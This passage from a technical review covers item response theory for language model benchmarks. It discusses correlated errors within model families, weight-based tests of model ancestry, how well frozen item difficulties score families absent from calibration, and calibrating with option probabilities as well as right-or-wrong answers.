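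These are raw correlations, and they would be well above zero even for unrelated models, because all models tend to pass easy items and fail hard ones. A calibration already accounts for that part. Yang and Chen describe a model's results as the sum of a part common to all models, a part common to the family and a part of its own. If siblings correlate at ρ<sub>w</sub> and unrelated models at ρ<sub>b</sub>, the correlation that remains after removing the part common to all models is

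$$r = \frac{\rho_w - \rho_b}{1 - \rho_b}$$

This r is the one that belongs in the design effect. Applied to several of Yang and Chen's comparisons, the formula gives:

| Related models | Siblings | Unrelated models | Remaining r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 leaderboard families, against all other providers | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.41 |
| The same families, against models of similar accuracy | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.27 |
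| Successive versions from one developer, in Kim and colleagues' data | 0.78 | 0.48 | 0.58 |
| The 20 Qwen variants, against a Yi model | 0.56 | 0.37 | 0.29 |

The second row is the fairest comparison, because siblings usually have similar accuracy and models of similar accuracy pass similar items. The Qwen variants' correlation is 0.56 here rather than 0.90 because this figure, like those in the first two rows, is based on scores that weight each benchmark equally. With equal weights, small benchmarks such as GSM8K, which has less than a tenth as many questions as MMLU, contribute most of the random variation.

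The correlation between related models depends heavily on the benchmark. In a second family, five full fine-tunes of the smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B, Yang and Chen found a correlation between siblings of 0.94 on MMLU but only 0.40 on GSM8K. Fine-tuning had disrupted each model's arithmetic differently but left their answers to factual questions almost unchanged. Relatives are therefore most alike on MMLU, the benchmark that Paquin and Jain calibrated.

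For MMLU alone, the 12 leaderboard families had a median correlation of about 0.68. If the figure for unrelated models is 0.48, the remaining r is about 0.4, ten times the value implied by the Mantel-Haenszel test. However, that test compares whole architecture families, which may include several sizes and generations, while models in a leaderboard family share one organisation and one base. The 0.4 is also probably too high, because the unrelated models were not matched on accuracy.

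Between these two values, 50 equal families of 20 would be equivalent to about 120 to 600 independent models, and the standard error for a well-matched item would be 0.08 to 0.18 logits. Paquin and Jain used their difficulties to study which features of a question's text make it hard. For that purpose, even an error of 0.18 logits is small compared with the spread of 2.24. But "harmless" is too strong for an evaluator who wants accurate standard errors or plans to pick individual items.

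### Items chosen to fool a relative

A benchmark of grammar questions provides evidence of shared errors that does not depend on correlations. For *M-GATE*, Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený (2026) asked linguists to write sentences in 30 languages whose grammaticality language models would misjudge. A sentence qualified only if at least two of five models misjudged it: Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-4o, Llama 4 Maverick, Grok 4.1 Fast and DeepSeek V3.1. The final test has 100 sentences per language.

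This selection is bound to lower the panel models' own scores. To test whether it also lowered their relatives' scores, Burkert and colleagues rescored every model once for each panel model's family, using only the sentences that had qualified without input from that family. They scored models by the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for random answers and 1 for perfect ones. Meta's family gained 0.11 relative to the other models, and DeepSeek's and xAI's each gained 0.07.

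The effect persisted without the panel members. Sentences chosen to fool Grok 4.1 Fast also lowered the scores of Grok 4.20 and Grok 4.3, which had no part in choosing them. These effects are large for a test on which the best model scored only 0.36. Low general ability cannot explain them, because the comparison is with the other models. The Grok models evidently share weaknesses on particular items, which is a family item effect.

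Google's family gained only 0.02, however, and OpenAI's lost 0.01. Gemini 3 Flash was the strongest panel member in the researchers' earlier tests, so perhaps few sentences depended on it to qualify. GPT-4o may be too different from OpenAI's later GPT-5 models. A shared developer does not guarantee shared errors, and using a single value of r for all families is a simplification.

### Differences within a lineage

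Family effects are only one kind of departure from the 1PL. In *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) looked for departures of any kind in the responses of 1,348 language models to 5,761 items from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks. They used the latent space item response model (LSIRM), which places every model m and every item i at a point on a map and subtracts the distance between them:

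$$\text{logit}\, P = \theta_m + \beta_i - \lVert z_m - w_i \rVert$$

Here β is the item's easiness, and z and w are the positions of the model and the item. Two models with the same ability can be close to different items and so do well on different parts of the benchmark. Models that share strengths and weaknesses end up close together, whether or not anyone knows they are related.

Luo and colleagues checked that these distances were more than noise by withholding responses from a cohort of 100 models. The comparison model already let each language model's performance vary across 107 combinations of task and correct answer. Adding the map still reduced the average prediction loss from 0.354 to 0.332, and the loss fell in all ten overlapping withheld samples. Ability and difficulty therefore leave out real structure in the responses.

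Much of that structure was related to which answer was correct. On a logic task called Web of Lies, BgGPT got all 122 items with the answer "Yes" right and all 128 items with the answer "No" wrong. Hebrew-Gemma did exactly the opposite. Both models are built on Google's Gemma, so a single effect for the Gemma family would average these two patterns to roughly zero and describe neither model.

More closely related models can differ too. Two versions of Mistral 7B that differ in their final stage of training had total scores only 17 correct answers apart out of 5,761. On a task about humorous misspellings, one did about 30 percentage points better when the correct option was A, and the other did about 35 points better when it was C.

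When sibling models have opposite habits, their errors partly cancel, so a family is more informative than one would expect from a high r. But such habits affect whole groups of items at once. If most models in a cohort lean towards "Yes", all the items whose answer is "Yes" will look too easy, and adding more of those items to a test will not average the error out.

### Finding undisclosed relatives

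Evaluators can correct for ancestry only if they know it, and developers often do not disclose it. Yang and Chen examined the public history of 10,019 submissions to the Hugging Face leaderboard and found that submitters had named a base model for only 16.2%.

When two models' weights are public, they can show whether the models share ancestry. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) describes a test based on the order in which a network stores its hidden units, the intermediate values it computes. This order has no effect on the network's output, so two models trained from separate random weights should have similar units in the same positions only by chance. A fine-tuned copy keeps similar units in the same positions as the original because fine-tuning changes the units' weights without reordering them. The test matches each hidden unit in one model with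 a similar unit in the other, then calculates how strongly the positions of the matched units correlate. If the models are independent, the matching is equivalent to a random shuffle, which gives an exact p-value.

Zhu and colleagues applied the test to all 210 pairs among 21 models with the Llama 2 architecture and correctly identified all 69 related pairs. It worked even for Llemma, a mathematics model whose developers had continued training Llama 2 on another 750 billion tokens, more than a third of the original amount. The test also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked Mistral model, descends from Meta's Llama 2-70B, so grouping models by developer would have put it in the wrong family.

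A second version of the test first aligns the hidden units of the two models, so it also works when the models have different architectures or when a developer has deliberately reordered the units. It gives only approximate p-values, but it can trace individual layers. With it, Zhu and colleagues identified the layers of Llama 3.1-8B that Meta had used to build the smaller Llama 3.2-3B.

Neither version covers every relationship that matters for calibration. Zhu and colleagues define independence by the random starting weights, so two models count as independent even if they were trained on the same data or one was trained on the other's outputs. Such models may still share errors. The tests also cannot be run on closed models, whose weights are not available.

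For closed models, the evidence of shared ancestry is indirect. Shared wrong answers can reveal a near-copy, as with text-unicorn and palmyra-x-v3. A shared tokenizer, the program that cuts text into pieces for a model to process, is weaker evidence because a developer can adopt another company's tokenizer and still train a model from scratch. Burkert and colleagues found that Mistral's and NVIDIA's tokenizers gave identical figures in every language, including about 13 times as many tokens for Khmer text as for similar English text, and they suspect a common lineage.

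It may be more useful to group models by how strongly their deviations correlate after calibration, since shared errors distort the difficulties. This approach has the weakness that Jo, Garg and Raghavan found. In a homogeneous cohort, calibration absorbs the shared errors into the difficulties and leaves little correlation to detect.

### Deduplicating, weighting and modelling

Once the families are known, the simplest correction is to delete exact duplicates. This reduces Paquin and Jain's cohort from 1,000 to 869 models, still about 17 for each combination of base and size. With an r of 0.3 among the distinct models, the effective number is 147, no better than the 149 for 50 families of 20. Deduplication stops one checkpoint from counting several times, but it leaves the much larger number of near-copies.

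Keeping a single model from each family would remove those too, but it would shrink the cohort to 50 models, while the full set has an effective size of 149 at an r of 0.3. This makes sense only if siblings are almost identical. At an r of 0.9, the full set has an effective size of only 55, so little would be lost.

Weighting keeps all the data, but the evaluator multiplies each model's contribution to the log-likelihood by one over the size of its family, so that every family counts equally. This changes nothing if the families are the same size, but it can help a great deal if one family dominates. Suppose a cohort has one family of 320 models and 34 families of 20, with an r of 0.3. Without weighting, the effective number is 28, because the large family's errors make up almost a third of every average. Weighting raises it to 105.

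Weighting families equally can also reduce the effective number of models. Suppose a cohort has ten families of 50 models and another 50 models without relatives, and r is 0.1. The effective number is 101 if every model counts equally but 70 if every family does, because most of the weight then falls on the 50 single models and much of the information in the large families is wasted. The best weights lie in between and depend on r. Weighting families equally also changes what is estimated, from difficulty for the average leaderboard entry to difficulty for the average family, and the result depends on how the evaluator groups models into families.

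The software's usual standard errors will be wrong whatever the weights, because they assume independent models. A better method is to draw whole families at random with replacement, recalibrate, and repeat. The spread of the resulting difficulty estimates includes the differences between families. This works reasonably well with 50 families but poorly with four.

The third option is to estimate the family item effects together with the other parameters. For Paquin and Jain's data, that means about 700,000 effects, one for each of 50 families on each of 14,042 items, with an average of 20 responses per effect. A hierarchical prior with a common standard deviation τ would make this manageable. The data would determine τ, and with it each family's weight, so the evaluator would not have to choose the weights by hand. Nesting only the abilities in families, as in the OpenGameEval calibration,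 does not achieve this.

The evaluator would have to make each family's effects average zero over the items to keep them separate from ability. The LSIRM doesn't require family labels because it estimates from the responses which models behave alike, but its two map coordinates per model can capture only the broadest patterns.

The evidence for these corrections is thin. Paquin and Jain tested how deduplication affected their conclusions about models, but not how it affected the item difficulties. The correlation between a model's ability and its sensitivity to complex questions changed by no more than 0.002, but the share of the top 50 models overall that fell outside the top 50 on STEM questions rose from 22% in the full cohort to 28.8% after deduplication.

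Luo and colleagues tested the modelling approach on interactions in general, not on families. Their map improved predictions of withheld responses from models already in the cohort. However, a more detailed response model does not necessarily give better scores. In a separate experiment, 17 models chose between labelled options such as A and B, and Luo and colleagues added terms to absorb each model's tendency to do better on some labels. When they added the terms, the rank correlation with results from a format without labels fell from 0.98 to 0.88.

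Neither study compares calibration using family weights or a family item effect with calibration that omits them, so the gains described here for both methods are calculated from the formulas. A direct test would calibrate the items by each method on half of the families and compare the resulting difficulties with those from the other half.

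## Scoring a family of models that was absent from calibration

Evaluators usually calibrate items once and then use them to score models released later. Sometimes the calibration cohort included no models from a new model's family, because the developer is new or has changed how it builds models. The evaluator can then keep the item parameters fixed, refit them with the new models included, or fit separate parameters for the new family.

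### How a new family can differ

If a family is stronger or weaker than every model in the cohort, few items match its level, so its abilities are estimated less precisely. With 100 items spread evenly between difficulties of −2 and 2, the standard error of a 1PL ability estimate is 0.23 for a model at 0 and 0.59 for a model at 4. The stronger model's estimate also depends on the shape of the item curves at abilities no calibration model had, as did the estimates for the five outside models scored with Wang and colleagues' items.

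A family can also have ordinary ability but a different pattern of easy and hard items. Such differences appear even between whole benchmarks. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026) fitted a line to 34 models to predict scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, from scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair. Google's models averaged 5.5 percentage points above the line, and Anthropic's averaged 6.9 points below it.

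Finally, a family can reach its answers by a different process, such as reasoning at length or running code. A response model has no term for the process, so its effects appear as shifts in item difficulty, often large ones that affect whole groups of items. Suppose a test consists of arithmetic and factual questions, all with a difficulty of 0. A model of ability 0 gets a calculator, which makes the arithmetic questions three logits easier for it. If half the questions are arithmetic, it answers 73% of the test correctly and gets an ability estimate of 0.98. The estimate rises to 1.83 if four fifths are arithmetic and falls to 0.37 if one fifth are. None of these estimates fits the model's performance well on either kind of question.

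### The error from frozen parameters

Suppose the new family finds item i easier by δ<sub>i</sub> logits than the frozen difficulty implies. A model of ability θ then passes with probability

$$P_i = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta - b_i + \delta_i)}}$$

The evaluator does not know the shifts and uses the frozen 1PL. Maximum likelihood picks the ability at which the predicted number of passes equals the actual number. On average, the estimate θ̂ therefore satisfies

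$$\sum_i \left[ \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta - b_i + \delta_i)}} - \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\hat\theta - b_i)}} \right] = 0$$

For small shifts, each term is approximately w<sub>i</sub>(δ<sub>i</sub> − (θ̂ − θ)), where w<sub>i</sub> = p<sub>i</sub>(1 − p<sub>i</sub>) is the information that the item provides about ability. Solving for the error gives

$$\hat\theta - \theta \approx \frac{\sum_i w_i \delta_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

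The error in ability is approximately the average shift, weighted by information. Under a 2PL model, highly discriminating items also get more weight. The approximation fails for large shifts. In the calculator example where half the items are arithmetic, it would give an error of 1.5 instead of 0.98.

If the shifts are independent, average zero over the item bank and have a standard deviation of τ, the error on n equally informative items has a standard deviation of τ/√n:

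| Items | Shifts with SD 0.4 | Shifts with SD 1 | Response noise, one trial per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.13 | 0.32 | 0.63 |
| 25 | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| 100 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

With one trial per item, the shifts add little to the total error. On 25 items with shifts of one logit, the error rises from 0.40 to 0.45. The shifts matter more with repeated trials, which reduce only the response noise. With 40 trials on each of the 25 items, the usual standard error would be 0.06, but the actual error would be about 0.21.

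Models from the same family that take the same short test share the error from the shifts, so comparisons among them are unaffected. However, averaging their scores does not make the family's position relative to other families more accurate.

A standard deviation of 0.4 is at the upper end of what Paquin and Jain's Mantel-Haenszel results imply for established families. Larger shifts occur between other groups of responses. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) compared the difficulty of the same questions in English and other languages. The average absolute shift was 1.14 logits on MGSM, a set of mathematics problems, and 1.50 logits on MMLU. Estimation error inflates these averages, and they come from a change of language rather than of model family, but a shift of one logit is realistic for a hard case.

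### An absent family or a stronger one

Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, tested missing relatives and greater ability separately. They calibrated on 30 models from a Hugging Face leaderboard and predicted other models' full-benchmark scores from 10% of the items. One of their methods, gp-IRT, combines predictions from a response model with a weighted average of the observed results. The table compares its typical (root-mean-square) error with that of a plain average over randomly chosen items, in percentage points:

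| Models scored | gp-IRT | Plain average |
|---|---|---|
| Similar to the calibration models, seven benchmarks | 2.35 | 3.54 |
| Strongest 30%, calibrated on the weakest half | 4.28 | 3.82 |
| Similar to the calibration models, six benchmarks | 2.33 | 3.51 |
| A family absent from calibration, six benchmarks | 2.61 | 3.34 |

Withholding a family from calibration increased gp-IRT's error by about 0.3 points, whereas scoring much stronger models increased it by 1.9 points and made gp-IRT less accurate than the plain average. Bowyer and colleagues' regression methods did far worse on the stronger models, with errors above 11 points. A regression learns how answers relate to scores among weaker models, while an item response curve at least gives a rule for extrapolating to stronger ones.

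The family test may be too easy. Its five families were Qwen, Google, IBM Granite, Meta Llama and 01.AI, and these labels resemble the names of the organisations' accounts. If models were grouped by account, other people's fine-tuned copies of Llama could have stayed in the calibration when Meta's own models were withheld.

Methods other than gp-IRT also have difficulty with stronger models. *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) assessed 11 prediction methods on 19 benchmarks. All the methods relied on similarity between models, and their performance fell markedly on models stronger than those used for training.

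### ATLAS and the Mixtral family

Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) withheld a much larger family in *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*. Their adaptive test, ATLAS, uses a 3PL calibrated on thousands of leaderboard models. For the ARC benchmark of science questions, they calibrated on 3,296 models, leaving out all 321 in the Mixtral family, and then scored the Mixtral models with the frozen parameters. In a separate test, they calibrated on 2,998 models released before May 2024 and scored 322 later ones.

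The ranges in the table cover three rules for when to stop testing. Both columns give average absolute errors, in units of the ability scale and as a proportion of the items:

| Models scored | Ability error | Accuracy error |
|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 0.084 to 0.120 | 0.032 to 0.034 |
| Mixtral family | 0.091 to 0.109 | 0.044 to 0.045 |
| Later models | 0.126 to 0.162 | 0.044 to 0.045 |

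The ability error hardly changed for the Mixtral family, but this error is a weak test of the item parameters. It is the difference between ability estimates from the short test and the whole item bank, which both use the same frozen parameters. Highly informative items dominate both estimates, so if those items behave differently for a new family, both estimates can shift together and leave the error nearly unchanged.

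The accuracy error compares a prediction with the number of items the model actually passed, which does not depend on the calibration. It rose by about a third, or 1.1 percentage points. This modest increase was enough to remove the advantage of the longest version of the test, if that version was about as long for the Mixtral models as in the random split, where it averaged 89 items. The plain pass rate on 89 randomly chosen items would have an average error of at most 0.040, so it would have predicted the Mixtral models' accuracy at least as well. The shortest version, with about 30 items, still did much better than the plain pass rate on the same number of random items, whose average error could be as high as 0.07.

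Close relatives of the withheld Mixtral models probably stayed in the calibration cohort. Mistral made both Mixtral and the smaller Mistral 7B, which many leaderboard users fine-tuned. Li, Tang and colleagues describe no step that removed Mistral 7B's descendants. Hobbyists have also built models with the Mixtral architecture by combining several fine-tuned copies of Mistral 7B. If the researchers sorted models by architecture, some withheld models could have been built from models in the calibration cohort. The two groups in this test include 3,617 of the 4,164 models with ARC results, and the other 547 may have lacked architecture labels.

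Mixtral is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only part of its network for each piece of text, but this difference does not matter here because Mixtral answers multiple-choice questions as the other models do, without a tool or a long chain of reasoning. The later models are probably not very different from the earlier ones, since the leaderboard stopped adding ARC results in June 2024, before the first widely used reasoning models appeared.

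Even so, the later models had the largest ability errors, perhaps because they were stronger or because their patterns of success had changed. *Submodular Benchmark Selection* (2026) separated these two explanations when predicting scores on whole benchmarks. It split models by release date and measured the new models against their own average, which removes any general improvement. On HELM Lite, a smaller version of Stanford's HELM, the new models were still harder to predict than randomly chosen ones with every selection method tested. Without the adjustment, at least one method seemed to predict new models as well as random ones, because the general improvement was easy to predict. The result comes from a single split, but it is a reason not to treat every difference between old and new models as a difference in ability.

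### Three families withheld together

Balkır, Pernthaller and colleagues (2026), in *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items*, excluded related models from calibration more carefully. They had 21 models from six developers and calibrated only on the 14 from OpenAI, Google and Meta. They then ranked three models from the developers left out of calibration: Mixtral-8x7B, Qwen3-32B and Amazon's Nova Pro.

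Their response model is a 1PL adapted to scores between 0 and 1, such as the overlap between a summary and a reference text. They compared three ways of choosing items, using the same amount of testing for each, equivalent to at most 20 items per model. Across nine combinations of task and scoring method, Kendall's correlation between the resulting ranking of models and the ranking on all the items averaged 0.76 for adaptive tests, 0.63 for a fixed set of discriminating items and 0.58 for random items.

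Three models make only three pairs, and these correlations correspond to ordering about 88%, 82% and 79% of the pairs correctly. The researchers repeated each test with different random seeds but always ranked the same three models. The repetitions therefore show how much the choice of items matters, but not how well the method would work on other families.

The fixed set ranked the three models correctly in five of the nine combinations but put most pairs in the wrong order on both versions of TruthfulQA. Balkır and colleagues conclude that adaptive testing works better for new families because it adjusts the items to each model. Another explanation is that the two methods use different item parameters. The adaptive test selects items by difficulty alone, while the fixed set uses each item's correlation with the total score, estimated from 14 models made by three companies. Some of those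 correlations probably reflect differences between the companies, as with the inflated discriminations on safety benchmarks.

The failures on TruthfulQA are also less serious than they look. All 21 models scored within 0.7% of one another on the version that scores answers by similarity to reference answers. In the main experiment, 73% of model pairs were statistically tied on this version even when every item was used. GPT-4.1-nano graded the answers on the other version, and Balkır and colleagues warn that this may favour models from its own family. The calibration cohort contained five OpenAI models and the test set contained none, so any such bias would itself produce shifts for the new families.

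The calibration cohort also included models of the same kind as the withheld ones. Qwen3-32B, which was withheld, can reason before answering, as can GPT-5 mini, GPT-5 nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which were in the cohort.

### Leaving out each developer in turn

The widest test of frozen 1PL difficulties is in *Query-efficient model evaluation using cached responses* by Helm, Johnson and Priebe (2026). It covers 95 models from 20 developers on four HELM Lite tasks. For each developer, the researchers calibrated on the others' models, gave the withheld models a small random set of questions, and predicted their scores on the whole task. They compared the 1PL prediction with the plain score on the same questions. The figures are average absolute errors:

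| Task | 16 questions: 1PL / plain score | 64 questions: 1PL / plain score |
|---|---|---|
| LegalBench | 0.080 / 0.096 | 0.039 / 0.048 |
| MedQA | 0.073 / 0.087 | 0.036 / 0.043 |
| MATH | 0.065 / 0.079 | 0.031 / 0.039 |
| WMT-14 | 0.133 / 0.035 | 0.128 / 0.020 |

On the first three tasks, using difficulties estimated from other developers' models reduced the error by 16% to 21%, about as much as asking each model 40% to 60% more questions would. Frozen difficulties can help because they correct for a random set of questions that happens to be too easy or too hard.

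The missing families are unlikely to explain why the 1PL did badly on WMT-14, a translation task. Each translation receives a fractional score based on its overlap with a reference translation, but the 1PL is designed for pass-or-fail results.

Helm and colleagues' own method predicts a new model's score by comparing its answers with stored answers from other models. With very few questions, it did much better than the 1PL, partly because its predictions stay close to the average. With one LegalBench question, its error was 0.090, compared with 0.399 for the 1PL and 0.093 for predicting the other models' average score. Maximum likelihood gives no finite ability estimate after one response, and a prior on ability would probably remove much of the 1PL's disadvantage.

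This design has no control in which relatives stay in the calibration, so it shows that frozen difficulties can help with an absent family but not how much the family's absence reduces accuracy. Some relatives also remained. When the researchers withheld Google's models, including text-unicorn, they kept Writer's palmyra-x-v3 in the cohort, and Kim and colleagues found that these two models chose the same wrong answer almost every time. The newest of the 95 models date from about the end of 2024, and none was designed for extended reasoning.

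All three studies therefore support roughly the same limited claim, that item difficulties transfer fairly well between families of models that answer questions in similar ways. A more demanding test would be to calibrate only on models that answer directly, then score models that reason at length or use tools.

### Noticing that a family does not fit

An evaluator who freezes the item parameters can check whether they suit the new family, most usefully by comparing actual and predicted passes within groups of items, such as subjects or question formats. Suppose the frozen parameters predict that a new model will pass half of 100 chemistry questions. Chance alone gives a standard error of 5 passes. If chemistry is one logit easier for the model than its estimated ability implies, it will pass about 73, which is more than four standard errors above the prediction. A single model is enough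 to reveal a shift this large if the evaluator chose the groups before looking at the results.

Testing individual items for DIF is much harder. If each of three new models has an even chance of passing an item, the difficulty estimated from their responses has a standard error of 1.15 logits. All three will pass it one time in eight even if the item has no DIF, so no result on that item can be significant at the usual 5% level. A one-sided test would need at least five models. With three, an evaluator can detect only large surprises, such as all three passing an item that each had a 10% chance of passing. Testing 1,000 items with that predicted pass rate would produce about one such false alarm by chance.

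Running more trials per model does not fully solve the problem, because it does not reduce the models' individual deviations. If these have a standard deviation of one logit, the average of three models is typically off by about 0.58 logits, and an evaluator cannot easily distinguish that error from an effect of the whole family.

Person-fit statistics compare the probability of a test taker's whole pattern of responses with the probability typical of patterns the response model produces at the same ability. A language model that fails many easy items and passes many hard ones fits poorly, even if its total score is ordinary.

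These statistics work badly on adaptive tests, because an adaptive test chooses items that the model has roughly an even chance of passing. If every chance is one half, all patterns of passes and failures are equally probable, so no pattern can look unusual. An evaluator should therefore give at least one member of a new family a broad random sample of items, including some that look much too easy or too hard for it. The evaluator can also check the ability estimate against the raw score on that sample, which doesn't depend on item parameters.

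### What refitting changes

Refitting includes the newcomers in the calibration, but the new difficulties are a compromise between the new family and the old cohort. Suppose k newcomers join N models, an item is δ logits easier for the newcomers, and all the models provide equal information about it. The 1PL difficulty then falls by about

$$\frac{k}{N + k}\,\delta$$

If an item is one logit easier for three new models than for the 13 already in the calibration, adding the three lowers its estimated difficulty by 3/16 of that gap, or 0.19 logits. The new estimate is still 0.81 logits too high for the new models, and it is now 0.19 logits too low for the original 13. With 1,000 original models, adding the three lowers the estimate by only 0.003 logits, so the calibration looks stable even though it fits the new models almost as badly as before.

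Refitting does not improve the comparison between old and new models on the same short test either. Suppose the items are on average 0.2 logits easier for the newcomers. With frozen difficulties, the newcomers' ability estimates are 0.2 logits too high. When the difficulties are refitted to the 13 old models and three newcomers together, the newcomers' estimates are about 0.16 too high and the old models' about 0.04 too low, so the gap between the two groups is still wrong by 0.2.

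New models whose abilities differ greatly from those of the original models affect some items' difficulty estimates more than others. Suppose the 13 original models are spread evenly between abilities of −1 and 1, and three new models have an ability of 2.4. The new models provide 7% of the information about the difficulty of an item at 0, but 41% for an item at 2.4. A refit therefore adds the most information about items for which the original models provided the least, but the difficulty estimates for the hardest items then depend heavily on one family.

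Under a 2PL model, such new models influence the discrimination even more. For an item with difficulty 0 and discrimination 1, they would supply 55% of the information about the discrimination if the abilities and the difficulty were known. A one-logit family effect on that item would raise its estimated discrimination by about 0.2.

### Freezing, refitting or separate parameters

Freezing is the best default when the new models' abilities are within the cohort's range and the group residuals look ordinary. Old scores stay valid, and a change in a developer's results cannot come from a change in the item parameters. The evaluator should, however, widen the standard errors to allow for family shifts:

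$$SE_{\text{total}} = \sqrt{SE^2 + \frac{\tau^2}{n}}$$

The evaluator can estimate τ by withholding each existing family in turn and measuring how far the items shift for that family, after subtracting the part due to response noise. The formula assumes that the shifts are independent and the items equally informative, so it understates the error if, for example, all the chemistry items shift together.

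Refitting makes more sense when the new models are above the cohort's ability range, since they provide the only direct evidence about the hardest items. The evaluator then has to align the new scale with the old one and recalculate every published score. The alignment should use the models common to both calibrations, or items that show no sign of DIF, because otherwise a strong new family will shift the whole scale.

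In principle, separate item parameters would remove the misfit, but a small family cannot support them. For an item that half the new models pass, a separate difficulty has a sampling variance of about 4/k, where k is the number of new models. Ignoring the shift leaves an average squared error of τ². Separate difficulties therefore become more accurate only when

$$k > \frac{4}{\tau^2}$$

If shifts are typically one logit, it takes more than four models to estimate a family's own item difficulties more accurately than the common difficulties do. If shifts are typically 0.4 logits, it takes more than 25. Partial pooling uses a prior to combine the two estimates, so it can make better use of a small family. For three models and shifts of one logit, it would move each estimate 43% of the way from the common difficulty to the family's own, reducing the typical error from 1 logit to 0.76. With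 shifts of 0.4 logits, it would reduce the error only from 0.40 to 0.38.

If every item has separate parameters for each family, the evaluator must also assume that some items have the same difficulty for both families, or that the difficulty shifts average zero. Without one of these assumptions, the shifts can't be distinguished from a difference in ability.

Estimating one shift for each group of items is more practical. With three models answering 100 chemistry questions, an evaluator can estimate a common chemistry shift with a standard error of about 0.12 logits. For models that use a calculator or search the web, separate scores for the items the tool affects and the items it doesn't are more informative than one adjusted ability. An evaluator should also record the same model with and without the tool as two test takers, because the tool changes which items are hard.

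A well-measured family shift may not fit the family's next model. In *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models*, Anthropic's models had averaged 6.9 points below the line, but its later Opus 4.7 was 2.9 points above it. A new model's own responses may therefore be a better guide than its family. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) supports this for scores on whole benchmarks. It predicted the results of 27 models released between DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.1, each time using only older models and one, five or ten scores from the new one. Those few scores contributed more to the predictions than additional older models did.

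## Getting more information without more models

Most calibrations use only whether a language model answered each item correctly. On a multiple-choice question, a model also assigns a probability to each option, and these probabilities distinguish a confident right answer from a lucky one. Takayama and Shimizu calibrate items on both kinds of data, so they can use the probabilities and still include models that have only right-or-wrong records.

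### Answers and probabilities in one criterion

For each pair of a language model and an item, let W be the number of observations and Y their sum, counting a pass as 1, a failure as 0 and a probability as itself. A model that passed an item once and also gave the correct option a probability of 0.7 has W = 2 and Y = 1.7. Takayama and Shimizu write the 2PL's logit as η = 1.702a(θ − b) and choose the abilities and item parameters that minimise

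$$L = \sum_{m,i} \big[ W_{mi} \ln(1 + e^{\eta_{mi}}) - Y_{mi}\, \eta_{mi} \big]$$

If all the observations are passes and failures, this is the ordinary negative log-likelihood, apart from a constant. The derivative of one term with respect to η is Wμ − Y, where μ is the predicted chance of passing, so the fit compares a predicted total with an observed total. This comparison makes sense for fractions as well as for zeros and ones. The fractions don't have to follow any particular distribution, but passes and probabilities must have the same mean, μ.

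A probability is less noisy than an answer. Suppose a model has a 70% chance of answering an item correctly. A single answer is recorded as 1 or 0, so it misses 0.7 by at least 0.3, while a recorded probability should be close to 0.7. More generally, a probability Q lies between 0 and 1, so Q² is never larger than Q, and

$$\text{Var}(Q) = E(Q^2) - \mu^2 \le \mu - \mu^2 = \mu(1 - \mu)$$

The right-hand side is the variance of a single pass-or-fail result. The inequality does not show how much smaller the variance of a probability is, so Takayama and Shimizu had to assume a value for their simulations.

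### The simulated gains

The simulation used 100 items and gave each model five observations of each available type per item. When the 2PL predicted a 50% chance of passing, the simulated probabilities had a standard deviation of 0.11 around that prediction, compared with 0.5 for a single answer, so a probability had about 1/21 of the variance of an answer.

Errors in the item parameters fell at the usual 1/√N rate from 100 models upwards for both types of response, but probabilities gave smaller errors at every cohort size.

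Adding 50 models with probabilities to 100 models with answers reduced the standard errors slightly more than adding another 100 models with answers. A short calculation for a well-matched item shows why. If a probability has variance v, an answer has variance 21v, and the average over 100 answers has variance 0.21v. The two additions change it to

$$\frac{100 \times 21v + 50v}{150^2} = 0.096v \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{200 \times 21v}{200^2} = 0.105v$$

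Averaging answers together with probabilities can make the estimate less precise. The average over 100 probabilities has a variance of 0.010v, and adding 100 answers raises this to 0.055v, which more than doubles the standard error. Getting back to the original precision would take about 1,900 added answers, each from a different model. Takayama and Shimizu found the same pattern, with errors that rose at first and then fell as they added more models with answers.

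This happens because the criterion gives every observation the same weight. If the evaluator weighted each observation by the inverse of its variance, adding answers would never make the average less precise. Adding 50 probabilities to 100 answers would then cut the standard error by about 70% instead of by a third. Takayama and Shimizu leave such weights to future work.

### Noise within models and differences between them

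The advantage of probabilities in Takayama and Shimizu's simulation is probably far larger than it would be for real models. They drew a new error for every repeat, so repeating a measurement averages the error out. Real models' deviations on particular items recur in every attempt, as in Wang and colleagues' nine-model panel, so repeating doesn't average them out. These deviations affect recorded probabilities too.

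Suppose N independent models each attempt an item R times and pass with a typical chance of p, and their deviations have a standard deviation of τ logits. The variance of the estimated 1PL difficulty is then about

$$\text{Var}(\hat{b}) \approx \frac{\tau^2}{N} + \frac{1}{N R\, p(1 - p)}$$

More attempts reduce only the second term. The table divides 360 attempts on one item among different numbers of models, for deviations of one logit and a pass rate of one half. The errors are in logits:

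| Models | Attempts per model | Error from deviations | Error from attempts | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 40 | 0.33 | 0.11 | 0.35 |
| 36 | 10 | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| 360 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.12 |

Exact probabilities would remove only the error from attempts. If the models are related, the error from deviations is larger, because it depends on the effective number of models, which is smaller than N.

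Without deviations, a model with five recorded probabilities provides about as much information as 21 models with five answers each, but deviations of one logit reduce that to fewer than two models.

Treating repeated attempts as separate test takers understates the standard error. Takayama and Shimizu describe a medical ethics study in which Ebara and colleagues used repeated runs of four language models as simulated respondents. If four models made 40 attempts each and the software counted them as 160 independent respondents, it would report a standard error of 0.16 logits for a well-matched item. With deviations of one logit, the actual standard error would be about 0.52.

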